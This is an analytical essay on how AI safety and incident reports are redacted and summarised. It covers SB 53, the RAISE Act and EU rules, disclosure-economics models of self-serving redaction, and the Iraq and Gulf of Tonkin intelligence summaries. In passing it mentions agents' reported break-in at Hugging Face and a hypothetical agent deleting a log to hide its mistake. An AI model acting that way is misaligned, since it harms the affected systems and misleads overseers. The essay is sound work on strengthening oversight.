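Under California's SB 53, AI developers that redact a published safety document must explain the cuts where they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the act as passed, a redaction must also be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, such as trade secrets or public safety. A developer that cut a passage only because it was embarrassing would break the law. But the act gives no official the right to read the unredacted text to check. The state's attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to sue.

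The act also bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, are also barred from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Neither ban covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

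These bans probably cover half-truths, since a statement can mislead without being false. They are less likely to cover silence, because the clause has nothing like section 11(a)'s language about omitted facts, though the act partly fills that gap by listing what developers must publish. The bans are limited more tightly by subject matter. The act counts only risks of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage as catastrophic, so a company that published a misleading account of a smaller break-in could argue that it had made no statement about catastrophic risk.

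Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that publishes a misleading statement breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

Employees may be the best check on the summaries. The act protects staff who handle critical safety incidents if they report their employer to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the act's transparency rules. These employees may well have read both the full record and the published version. The protection helps only if someone inside the company notices the problem and is willing to report a colleague's work.

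New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, signed in March 2026, borrows much of California's language. Developers may redact their transparency reports for the same reasons as in California. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *New York S 8828*, adds that they must explain redactions and keep full records for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, members of the public can't sue under the act.

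The European Union distinguishes more clearly between what the regulator reads and what the public reads. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, unredacted except where national security law requires redaction. They also publish a summarized version if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but can leave out details that would weaken those safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

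The AI Office can therefore compare the two versions, which no California official has a right to do under SB 53. But even the unredacted report is the company's own account of its model. To check that account against the transcripts, the AI Office would have to use its separate powers to demand documents or test the model.

### Who checks, against what, and with what result

| Law | Who sees the full record | What the account must do | What happens if it fails |
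|---|---|---|---|
| CIPA, section 6(c) | The trial judge and any appeals judges | Leave the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defense | The government discloses the secret or risks losing some or all of its case |
| SEC Rule 10b-5(b) | Nobody outside the company, unless a lawsuit brings it out | Contain no false statements or half-truths about material facts | Investors or the SEC can sue |
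| FOIA | A judge who chooses to inspect it | Withhold only what an exemption covers | The judge orders the agency to release more |
| California SB 53 | Nobody outside the developer by right | Make only necessary redactions, explain them, and not mislead about catastrophic risk | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as in California, unless new regulations change this | Much the same as in California | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
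| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office gets the unredacted model report, though not automatically the transcripts | Describe risk results and safeguards at a high level | The AI Office can demand more information, and the EU can fine companies that break the act |

Of these laws, CIPA comes closest to testing whether a summary is decision-preserving, and it is the only one that requires someone with the full record to approve the summary before its reader relies on it. This approach would be hard to apply to every AI safety document, because a judge in a criminal case has months to consider one defendant and one trial, while a published summary has many readers who face different decisions.

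California could easily borrow part of the method because developers must already keep the text they redact. The legislature could let a state official inspect a sample of that text in confidence. The official would need to check both whether each deletion was permitted and whether the published version misleads. Otherwise the inspection, like Walton's, would miss permitted deletions that make the published version misleading.

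### What an incident report must contain

A company that files California's brief report of a critical safety incident may correct it later but doesn't have to, whereas a US intelligence agency that changes its view of a source must tell everyone who received the tearline. New York's RAISE Act also makes corrections optional, but its reporting deadline is 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. The shorter deadline helps a regulator who has to act fast, but a report written in three days will contain more guesses, so corrections will matter more.

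*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may not have had to report the attack at all, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, and the guidance that extends the definition to cybersecurity breaches isn't binding. OpenAI might have avoided the complaint by arguing that it owed no report, which creates the same perverse incentive to say nothing as the half-truth rule.

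GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve. This would matter because California's five-year rule covers the text that a developer cuts from a published document but does not mention the transcripts behind it. A company could keep every redacted paragraph but delete the only evidence of whether those paragraphs were accurate. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which would give someone outside the company a reason to read that evidence.

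Federal agencies have moved in the same direction through voluntary guidance. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Such a report would give readers far more information than California's form.

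Hoefer points out that a report detailed enough to prevent further incidents is also useful to anyone suing the company over the one it describes. It may record what engineers knew and when. Company lawyers will want to cut those passages and will often be able to find a permitted reason. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. New York may be able to test a fuller report without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office write regulations requiring more information after a critical safety incident.

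## What disclosure theory predicts about redaction

No official in California has a right to compare a redacted AI safety document with the original, so readers have to infer what the missing parts contain. Economists have studied this kind of inference since about 1980, mostly with sellers and investors in mind. In many of their models, the person who holds the information can't lie but can leave things out, which is roughly the position of a company that redacts a report. The models show when a careful reader can infer what was left out, and how permission to withhold some findings makes it easier to hide others.

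### A formal definition of decision-preserving

Let θ stand for what an agent actually did, x for the full record, and s(x) for the summary that an editor makes from it. A reader chooses an action, such as halting the agent, whose cost depends on θ. Write a*(x) for the action with the lowest expected cost given the full record, and a(s(x)) for the action the reader takes after seeing only the summary. The summary is decision-preserving for that reader if

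a(s(x)) = a*(x)

An editor's method is decision-preserving if this holds for every record the editor might have to summarize.

Statisticians have a stricter standard called sufficiency. A summary is sufficient if a reader who has it would learn nothing more about θ from the full record. For example, the number of tosses and the number of heads are sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds no information about it. *On Experiments* (2025) explains that sufficient statistics let a decision-maker compress an observation without losing information.

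In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell worked out what such losses mean for decisions. One source of information is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, perhaps by adding random noise. A summary is a garbling of its record. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Blackwell proved that source B is a garbling of source A exactly when every rational decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their prior beliefs and preferences. A sufficient summary therefore serves every reader as well as the full record would, while any other summary would leave some possible reader worse off. Since most substantial redactions destroy sufficiency, an editor has to know which readers and decisions the summary is for. Blackwell's ranking is also partial, so if one version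 of a report keeps the dates and another keeps the confidence levels, neither may be better for everyone.

Suppose an overseer halts an agent if the probability of misconduct is at least 80%. This threshold is right if halting a harmless agent causes a loss of 4 units and leaving a misbehaving one running causes a loss of 1. The full record supports a 70% probability that the agent deleted a log to hide a mistake. Letting it run then has an expected loss of 0.7, while halting it has an expected loss of 1.2 (a 30% chance of losing 4). The investigator writes, "The agent probably deleted the log to hide its mistake." An editor drops "probably", and the overseer takes the edited sentence to mean about 95% and halts the agent, even though letting it run had the lower expected loss.

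The version with "probably" would have worked, because on the US intelligence scale the word means 55–80%, which is below the threshold. The word isn't sufficient, because it doesn't distinguish 60% from 75%, but this overseer would act the same way in either case. An overseer who halts agents at 65% would need a number.

In Blackwell's framework, extra information can't make a rational reader worse off on average, because the reader knows how it was produced. The overseer in the example didn't know that the editor drops qualifiers, and might have done better with no summary. Researchers rarely test automated summarizers for this kind of failure. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) points out that even recent methods for compressing text are evaluated mainly on task quality or summary metrics, not on whether they preserve the decision the source implies.

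### Why silence can force full disclosure

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie on the label, but can leave it blank or state a minimum below the true number. If the seller writes "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with a blank label is empty. The seller can't gain from vagueness and might as well print the true number.

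Economists call this process unraveling. Jiang's lecture slides, *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding* (2023), illustrate it with a company whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If nobody disclosed anything, investors would price every company at 1/2, so companies worth more would disclose their value. Investors would then price a silent company at 1/4, so companies worth between 1/4 and 1/2 would disclose too. The price of a silent company would fall to 1/8 and keep falling until only the worst company had no reason to disclose.

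Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is as bad as it could be. Milgrom noted that the proof needs a strong condition, which is that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a report in which every redaction is visible and the company never has a legitimate reason to make one. Readers could then assume the worst about every redaction, and the company would gain nothing by redacting.

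Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. In one equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behavior), the salesman reports the most favorable observations and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A summary of a run with 554 tool calls has to leave most of them out, so it can be selective in this way even if nothing is redacted.

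### How legitimate secrecy gives cover

Unraveling stops when silence has a plausible innocent explanation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their company's future earnings. One answer was that investors can't be sure the manager has any information to release. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

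A redaction that a company has to make has the same effect as a manager having nothing to disclose. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu show in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) that Dye's model is equivalent to one where disclosure costs either nothing or an infinite amount, and only the sender knows which. The disclosure cost is close to infinite for a finding that contains a working exploit, but low for most findings about an agent's behavior. Withholding some information can even help the people a report is meant to protect. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender both receive an AI system's advice. Partial disclosure raises the defender's expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, but full disclosure leaves it at 1/2 because the attacker learns as much as the defender.

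To see how much legitimate redaction helps a company hide bad findings, suppose that each finding has a quality between 0 (worst for the company) and 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The company must redact a share p of its findings for legitimate reasons unrelated to their quality, and it can choose whether to publish or redact each of the others. Readers can see which findings are redacted but not why, and the company wants them to think as well of its agent as possible.

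Since all the bars look alike, readers assign them all the same expected quality, t. The company gains by publishing any finding better than t and hiding any finding worse than t. The bars are therefore a mixture:

- a share p of all findings, which the company had to redact and whose average quality is 1/2
- a share (1 − p)t, which the company chose to hide and whose average quality is t/2

Readers who understand this will set t equal to the average quality of the mixture:

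t = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p)t]

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0. The positive solution is

t = (√p − p)/(1 − p) = √p/(1 + √p)

If p is 0.25, t is 1/3, so the company hides the worst third of the findings it was free to publish. Out of 100 findings, it has to redact 25 and chooses to hide another 25. Readers rate every redaction at 1/3. This underrates the legitimate redactions, which average 1/2, and overrates the self-serving ones, which average 1/6.

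| Findings the company must redact | Share of the other findings it hides | All findings redacted | Share of redactions that are self-serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 44% | 80% | 20% |

The first row is the most surprising, because a single legitimate secret in 100 findings gives cover for nine self-serving redactions. A lightly redacted report hides fewer findings overall, but a larger proportion of its redactions are self-serving. The exact figures depend on the assumption that all qualities are equally likely, but the general pattern doesn't.

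Unmarked cuts probably hide unfavorable findings better than visible redactions do. If a reader can't tell whether a finding ever existed, the innocent explanation for its absence is that nothing happened, which usually reflects well on the agent.

Trade secrets are somewhat different because a company can publish them, but at a cost. Jiang's slides cover a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia in which every disclosure has the same fixed cost, c. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a company hides everything below 2c, so at a cost of 0.1 it hides the worst fifth. The cost is real and is the same for good and bad findings, but the company is willing to pay it only for the good ones. A regulator could confirm that every redacted passage contained a trade secret and still miss this bias.

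### What a trusted explanation changes

Suppose a reviewer whom readers trust has seen the full record and certifies each legitimate redaction. Readers can then rate the certified redactions at their true average of 1/2. Any uncertified redaction must be self-serving, so unraveling starts again and the company has to publish everything except the certified redactions.

Partial certification helps less than one might expect. In the case of 100 findings and 25 legitimate redactions, suppose the outsider certifies 20 of the 25. The five uncertified redactions still let the company hide 15 findings, compared with 25 without certificates.

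The explanation for a redaction has to come from someone with no stake in the result. A rational reader learns little from a company's own "trade secret" label unless there is a penalty for misusing it, and nobody routinely checks the justifications that California requires.

US company filings offer some evidence on whether businesses behave this way. The SEC requires companies to file their important contracts but lets them redact terms that are commercially sensitive and immaterial to investors. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022), Bao, Kim and Su describe a test that treats the amount of betting against a company's shares, adjusted for unrelated factors, as a sign that its managers knew something bad. Companies that faced more of this betting asked to redact more in the following quarter. Redaction requests tended to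 precede poor results when the betting was heavy and good results when it was light. This looks like Dye's mixture of self-serving and legitimate secrecy, although the measure of bad news is indirect.

Companies needed the SEC's approval for those redactions, so official review evidently didn't stop the practice. In 2019, the SEC dropped the requirement for most exhibits. Commissioner Robert Jackson voted against the change and warned that firms would "feel more free to redact as they wish", according to Law360's *3 Takeaways From SEC's Trim To Company Disclosure Rules* (2019). SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023) describes a study by Thompson, Urcan and Yoon that found redactions became 23% more frequent after the change. Some of the increase may be legitimate redactions that companies previously hadn't thought worth the paperwork. But the abstract of the study, *Do Companies Redact Material Information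 From Confidential SEC Filings?*, reports that insiders traded more after their companies filed redacted contracts than after unredacted ones, and that this difference grew after the SEC reduced its oversight. Insiders would have little reason to trade more if the redacted terms were immaterial.

### Steering a reader who knows the rules

An editor can also influence readers by deciding in advance what kind of result a report will contain. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and can choose how to investigate, but must report the result truthfully.

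If the investigation were perfectly accurate, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. Each of those 60 is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge convicts twice as many people as are guilty, despite knowing how the investigation works and reasoning correctly.

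The same arithmetic applies to the overseer who halts a run when the chance of misconduct reaches 80%. Suppose 90 of 100 suspicious runs involve misconduct. With no further information, the overseer would halt them all. The company then adopts a narrow definition of misconduct that excludes 39 of the 90 cases, and truthfully reports that 49 runs had no misconduct under that definition. The chance of real misconduct in each of those runs is 39 in 49, or just under 80%, so the overseer lets all 49 continue. A full account would have cleared only 10. Using the losses from the earlier example, the overseer loses 40 units by halting every run, 39 with the company's report and none with the full record. Although the report is accurate and the overseer has read the definition, the report saves only 1 of the 40 units that the full record would save.

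Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the sender can't distort or conceal a result after seeing it. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that if the prosecutor could say anything without penalty, the judge would ignore the prosecutor and always acquit. AI companies are usually somewhere between these two cases, because they can read the transcripts before choosing their words but take a legal risk if they invent facts.

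A company may be able to withhold details without committing to anything in advance. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that unraveling depends on a reader who responds to every small improvement in the news, as a share price does. An overseer who can only halt an agent or let it run doesn't respond that way. Suppose that a run's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the overseer lets it continue if the expected quality is at least 0.6. Full disclosure would let 40% of runs continue. If the company instead says "quality is at least 0.2" whenever that is true, the average quality of those runs is 0.6 and 80% of runs continue. A company with an excellent run has no reason to be more precise, because the overseer will let it continue anyway. Other outcomes are possible, since an overseer who insisted on exact figures could force the company to provide them.

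### Which assumptions fail for AI agents

These models assume that readers know how the company behaves and interpret its redactions correctly. If readers assumed every redaction hid an average finding, the company would hide everything below 1/2, however few legitimate secrets it had. In laboratory tests, many people aren't skeptical enough when information is withheld. Even a rational reader of an AI incident report would struggle to estimate p, because companies have published few such reports and outsiders have seen the full record behind even fewer. However, *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that in Dye's model, companies disclose more when the market processes their disclosures with some error. A plausible reason is that readers who are unsure how good a published finding is judge it partly by the average published finding, which makes the weakest ones look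 better than they are.

The models of Grossman and Dye also assume a single sender who wants to look good, but agent oversight often involves several senders. The agent may omit things from its own report before the company edits it, and the victim of an attack may publish a separate account. More sources usually help the reader, but *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that they can leave the reader worse off. When disclosing verifiable information is costly, each source may disclose less because it expects the others to inform the reader.

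Dye's original reason for silence, that the manager may not know anything, also fits AI companies quite well. If nobody has time to read the transcripts, "we didn't find that" is a believable explanation for a missing incident. A company could hide an incident behind that explanation as well as behind any legitimate redactions, so it may have a reason not to look very hard.

The worked example also assumed that legitimate redactions are no worse than average. This is doubtful for agents, because the most serious incidents often involve the most dangerous security details. If legitimate redactions had an average quality of 1/4 instead of 1/2, readers would be more suspicious of every redaction, and the company in the example could hide only about the worst fifth of its other findings. But certifying a redaction as legitimate would no longer show that the hidden material was harmless. Readers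 would also need to know whether that material affected the conclusions, and a redaction summary statement is meant to provide this information.

Disclosure theory assumes that readers can verify what they are told, and this is the assumption that agent oversight most clearly violates. Grossman's buyers can count the apples when they open the box, and anyone can weigh a diamond. Grossman contrasted such facts with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which is too vague to check. "The agent did not intend to deceive anyone" is closer to the doctor's claim, and most readers will never see the full record. Companies with nothing to hide have a related problem, because it is hard to prove that an agent did nothing wrong in millions of tokens of text. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unraveling breaks down when some senders cannot credibly set themselves apart. If outsiders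 cannot distinguish a well-behaved agent's record from one edited to hide misconduct, extreme skepticism would punish both companies equally, and neither would gain by publishing more.

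## Three intelligence summaries compared with the full record

Readers of a redacted report usually can't tell a necessary cut from a self-serving one. They sometimes can once a government declassifies the secret report behind a public summary, because they can compare the two and ask what each change protected. Removing a name may have protected an informant, but secrecy can't explain removing "we assess," because that protected nobody.

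Comparing a summary with the full record is also a better way to detect distortion than checking whether the summary turned out to be true, because a summary can faithfully repeat a report's mistakes, or distort the report and still be right by luck. The summary should be judged against what its editor had to work with at the time. For the *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), Senate Select Committee on Intelligence staff therefore tried to disregard anything learned after the 2003 invasion until they had finished analyzing the prewar material.

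Summaries that can be checked against the full record are a biased sample, because someone usually had to fight to get the record. Priest (2004) pointed out in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* that the changes in the public paper on Iraq would have been much harder to detect if Congress hadn't demanded a classified version. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, had resisted producing one. When the National Security Archive, a research group, requested the classified version, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text (*CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons*, 2004). The group also reports that senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to block the release of the agency's internal history of the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

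Few people would compare an undisputed summary with the full record, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often summaries mislead. But originators have the most reason to keep a record secret when its summary was bad, so some of the worst cases may never come out. These three well-known cases can show how summaries distort a record, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

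### The Iraq estimate and the white paper, 2002

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs. An estimate gives the joint view of the US intelligence agencies and records their disagreements. The agencies finished this one in about three weeks and issued it in classified form on October 1. Three days later, Tenet published a 28-page white paper, which the agencies also intended as the estimate's unclassified version. The key judgments, the summary at the front of each document, were almost identical in layout and substance, so the changes are easy to see. ("CW" means chemical weapons, and "WMD" means weapons of mass destruction.)

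| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin" and two other agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including mustard" and three others |
| Chemical weapons stocks | "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
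| Biological weapons program | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Concealment | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| Aluminum tubes | The Energy Department thinks they "probably are not part of the program" | "Some believe" they are probably for conventional weapons |
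| A drone aircraft | "Probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", with a footnote in which Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think it is probably for this purpose, with no footnote |
| Possible targets of biological weapons | None given in this judgment | "Potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

Removing "we assess" or "we judge" turns a sentence about what analysts believed into a plain statement about Iraq. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that cutting such phrases "misrepresented their judgments to the public", which had no access to the original.

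The line on chemical stocks lost more than any other. In the estimate, the agencies had acknowledged that they knew very little about the stockpile. The white paper's editors cut this statement of confidence, and a reader could easily suppose that the number had a sound basis. They kept the likelihood term "probably", so a quick check for missing hedges might pass the line. The same edit is still easy to make under Directive 203, which puts likelihood and confidence in separate sentences.

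The agencies that dissented on the tubes and the drone had the most relevant expertise. The Energy Department employed the government's nuclear specialists, and Air Force intelligence had primary responsibility for analyzing drones. The white paper named neither agency. It also omitted the view of the State Department's intelligence bureau, which saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program.

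Even the classified text gave a lopsided impression of the dispute over the tubes. The "most agencies" that thought Iraq wanted them for uranium centrifuges included two that collect intelligence but don't analyze all of it. The four agencies that did full analysis were split evenly. The white paper's phrase "most intelligence specialists" suggested that a majority of experts held this view, but the department with the most nuclear expertise disagreed.

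### How the drafters explained the changes

The intelligence officer in charge of the white paper told the committee's staff that "we" was cut for purely stylistic reasons. In May 2002, he had sent the analyst drafting the paper what he called a "non-substantive suggestion" to avoid the first person. He didn't yet know whether the paper would come from the intelligence agencies or from the government as a whole, in which case readers wouldn't know who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that everything under it was an assessment.

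This is believable, since the officer wrote his note months before the estimate existed and can't have been trying to strip out its caveats. But an editor can avoid "we" and keep the uncertainty. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and relied on phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". The 2002 editors could have written "US analysts judge" or "there is little specific information about the stockpile". The committee asked for other white papers to find out whether dropping "we" was normal practice, but had not received them when it reported.

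The drafters said they left out the names of the dissenting agencies for security reasons. If Iraq learned that a US agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it would know that this was a believable cover story. The concern is legitimate in principle, but it explains little here because the white paper already disclosed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Naming the Energy Department would have revealed to Iraq only who held that view, but it would have shown American readers that the doubters included the nuclear experts.

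Neither explanation accounts for the words about the US homeland, which the editors added. Elsewhere, the estimate said Iraq would try to attack the United States if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. The drafters had left that discussion out of the white paper, partly because their assignment covered what weapons Iraq had and not how it would use them. The added phrase restored the threat without the condition. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported that neither Tenet nor the official who had overseen the estimate could tell the committee who inserted it. Priest recounts that Tenet released the condition in a letter a few days after the white paper, but only after Senator Bob Graham and other Democrats who had read the estimate protested.

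Senator John D. Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, told reporters that the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario". He was nearly right, since no important change made Iraq look less dangerous overall. But the editors did soften some wording. They added "probably" to the list of chemical agents, and they called the tubes a "significant concern" where the estimate had found "compelling evidence" of a uranium program.

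The direction of the changes is weaker evidence of intent than it may seem. Nearly all the caveats in the estimate weakened the case against Iraq, so an editor who cut caveats for any reason, including style, would have strengthened that case. The homeland phrase is stronger evidence of intent, because a preference for shorter sentences wouldn't explain adding a threat.

### The draft that came before the estimate

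In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados (2008) published a July 2002 draft of the white paper, from about two months before senators requested the estimate. The draft had the same illustrations as the final version and much of the same argument. Prados found that every later change either added a charge against Iraq or strengthened one, and that the changes closely followed comments from a Pentagon policy office.

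The committee had already traced the paper to May 2002, when the CIA's deputy director asked for it after a meeting at the White House. By the time the staff decided that the draft needed key judgments, work on the estimate had begun, so they declassified the estimate's and used those. The white paper was therefore a previously drafted public case against Iraq with the estimate's conclusions placed at the front, rather than simply a summary of the estimate.

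Prados concluded that the agencies had censored themselves to suit the Bush administration. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons, although Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, noted that three Democratic senators disagreed. The July draft is good evidence that the paper was meant to persuade. It is weaker evidence of why particular caveats disappeared, since the draft didn't yet include the key judgments that lost them.

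Some of the distortion was already in the estimate. One State Department analyst told the committee's staff that with more time the key judgments would have better reflected "what was in the back of the book". A CIA analyst said the flat statement that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons should have begun with "we assess". The white paper's editors copied that sentence. A reviewer who compared the white paper only with the estimate's key judgments would have approved it, because the caveat in the body of the estimate was already missing from the key judgments.

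The British government published its own dossier on Iraq's weapons on September 24, 2002. The Butler Review, an official inquiry that reported in July 2004, found that the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, though not beyond them. The review said the wording might have led readers to think the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was, and it called the failure to pass on clear warnings about the intelligence's limits a serious weakness. It also criticized the drafters for including a claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes without saying which weapons they thought it referred to. When Prados compared the dossier with a draft from June, he found the final version more alarming, as in the American case.

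### The Gulf of Tonkin intercepts, 1964

On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, a US destroyer collecting intelligence in the Gulf of Tonkin. On the night of August 4, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and Congress passed a resolution that gave him broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia.

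The second attack almost certainly never happened. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) describes nearly 200 documents about the incident that NSA released in 2005 and 2006, more than 140 of them formerly top secret. The most important is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history that NSA historian Robert Hanyok wrote in 2001 for the agency's classified journal. It showed that North Vietnam's navy spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on August 2. Some writers still disagree. A 2010 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings* cited two American pilots who had seen gun flashes on the water.

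Hanyok found 122 relevant intelligence reports based on intercepted messages, but NSA had relied on only 15 for its official version. In October 1964, an NSA officer compiled a chronology of the incident. It used six of the 59 reports on the supposed second attack, and its introduction called the selection "representative". All six could be read as signs of North Vietnamese aggression. The other 53 included reports about the salvage work and about orders for North Vietnamese boats to stay away from the American ships.

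The omissions are damaging because the reports left out were the ones that contradicted the conclusion. The percentages alone are weak evidence, since any summary of 122 reports will leave most of them out. The count of six in 59 also doesn't measure what Johnson saw, because the chronology initially went to only ten recipients, all in the signals intelligence agencies. The chronology mattered more later, when NSA used it to answer congressional inquiries in 1968 and 1975.

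The summaries that NSA sent to officials in the first days after the incident had similar faults. One, issued on August 6, described intercepts that "demonstrate irrefutably" that North Vietnam had carried out a planned attack. NSA's rules required source notes in such reports, but these had none, and Hanyok had to do extensive research to trace the evidence. "Khoai had met the enemy", which appeared to describe the battle, was a rewritten order about what a torpedo boat should do when it met the enemy in future. An earlier summary mentioned two bombers shadowing the destroyers. The original message described two single-propeller planes, probably American, flying toward a North Vietnamese merchant ship.

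NSA also had a report that undercut its warning of an attack. A Marine listening post in South Vietnam had identified the boats that were supposedly preparing to strike, but about three hours later it reported that they were being towed or waiting for a tow. NSA acknowledged that those boats probably weren't involved and suggested that others had come from a base farther south. Hanyok calculated that these other boats would have had to travel at almost 70 miles an hour, about 58% faster than their top speed.

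### How "comrades" became "ships"

The most influential intercept was a message that NSA translated as a North Vietnamese report on the battle. The Navy's listening post at San Miguel in the Philippines had translated the critical phrase as "We sacrificed two comrades." NSA's version was "We sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay."

NSA had also merged two messages into one. San Miguel reported them four minutes apart, and the second had its own message number. The merged text looked like an account of a battle that had just ended. Hanyok thought the lost comrades were more likely casualties from August 2. The message was ready to send about an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Allowing for the time it took to write, encrypt and relay, its author must have composed it around the time the shooting started, too early to report the outcome.

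Nobody can now establish how the word changed, because the decrypted Vietnamese text is missing from NSA's archive. The Vietnamese words for "comrade" and "boat" don't resemble each other. The translators worked 12- to 16-hour shifts in a team of perhaps fewer than ten, and some were only a year or two out of language school. One recalled that they weren't sure whether the message referred to August 2 or August 4. They decided largely from the time of the intercept, which Hanyok called an analytic "coin toss". The finished translation gave no sign of this doubt.

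Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, reconstructed how the translation affected the decision in Washington. On the afternoon of August 4, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, discussed the possibility that there had been no attack. McNamara decided to hold the air strikes until he had a definite report. About an hour and a half later, Sharp called to say he was satisfied, citing the report that the North Vietnamese had sacrificed two ships, and McNamara let the strikes go ahead. In another call, Sharp told a general that the message "pins it down better than anything so far". San Miguel's wording had been one of the reasons for doubt, so the change from "comrades" to "ships" seems to have helped settle the decision to bomb North Vietnam.

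### What Hanyok thought the motive was

Hanyok thought the NSA staff believed the Navy's account, explained away the evidence against it and presented what was left as support. He didn't allege a conspiracy, and although he called the later summaries "deliberately skewed", he found no memo that ordered or justified the selection. Participants insisted that they hadn't bent to the administration's wishes, and he concluded that the evidence didn't support a theory of political pressure. He allowed that the first translation might have been an honest mistake, but fatigue and inexperience couldn't explain why the NSA was still leaving out contrary reports in October. In 2006, he described the overall effort as "most likely deliberate".

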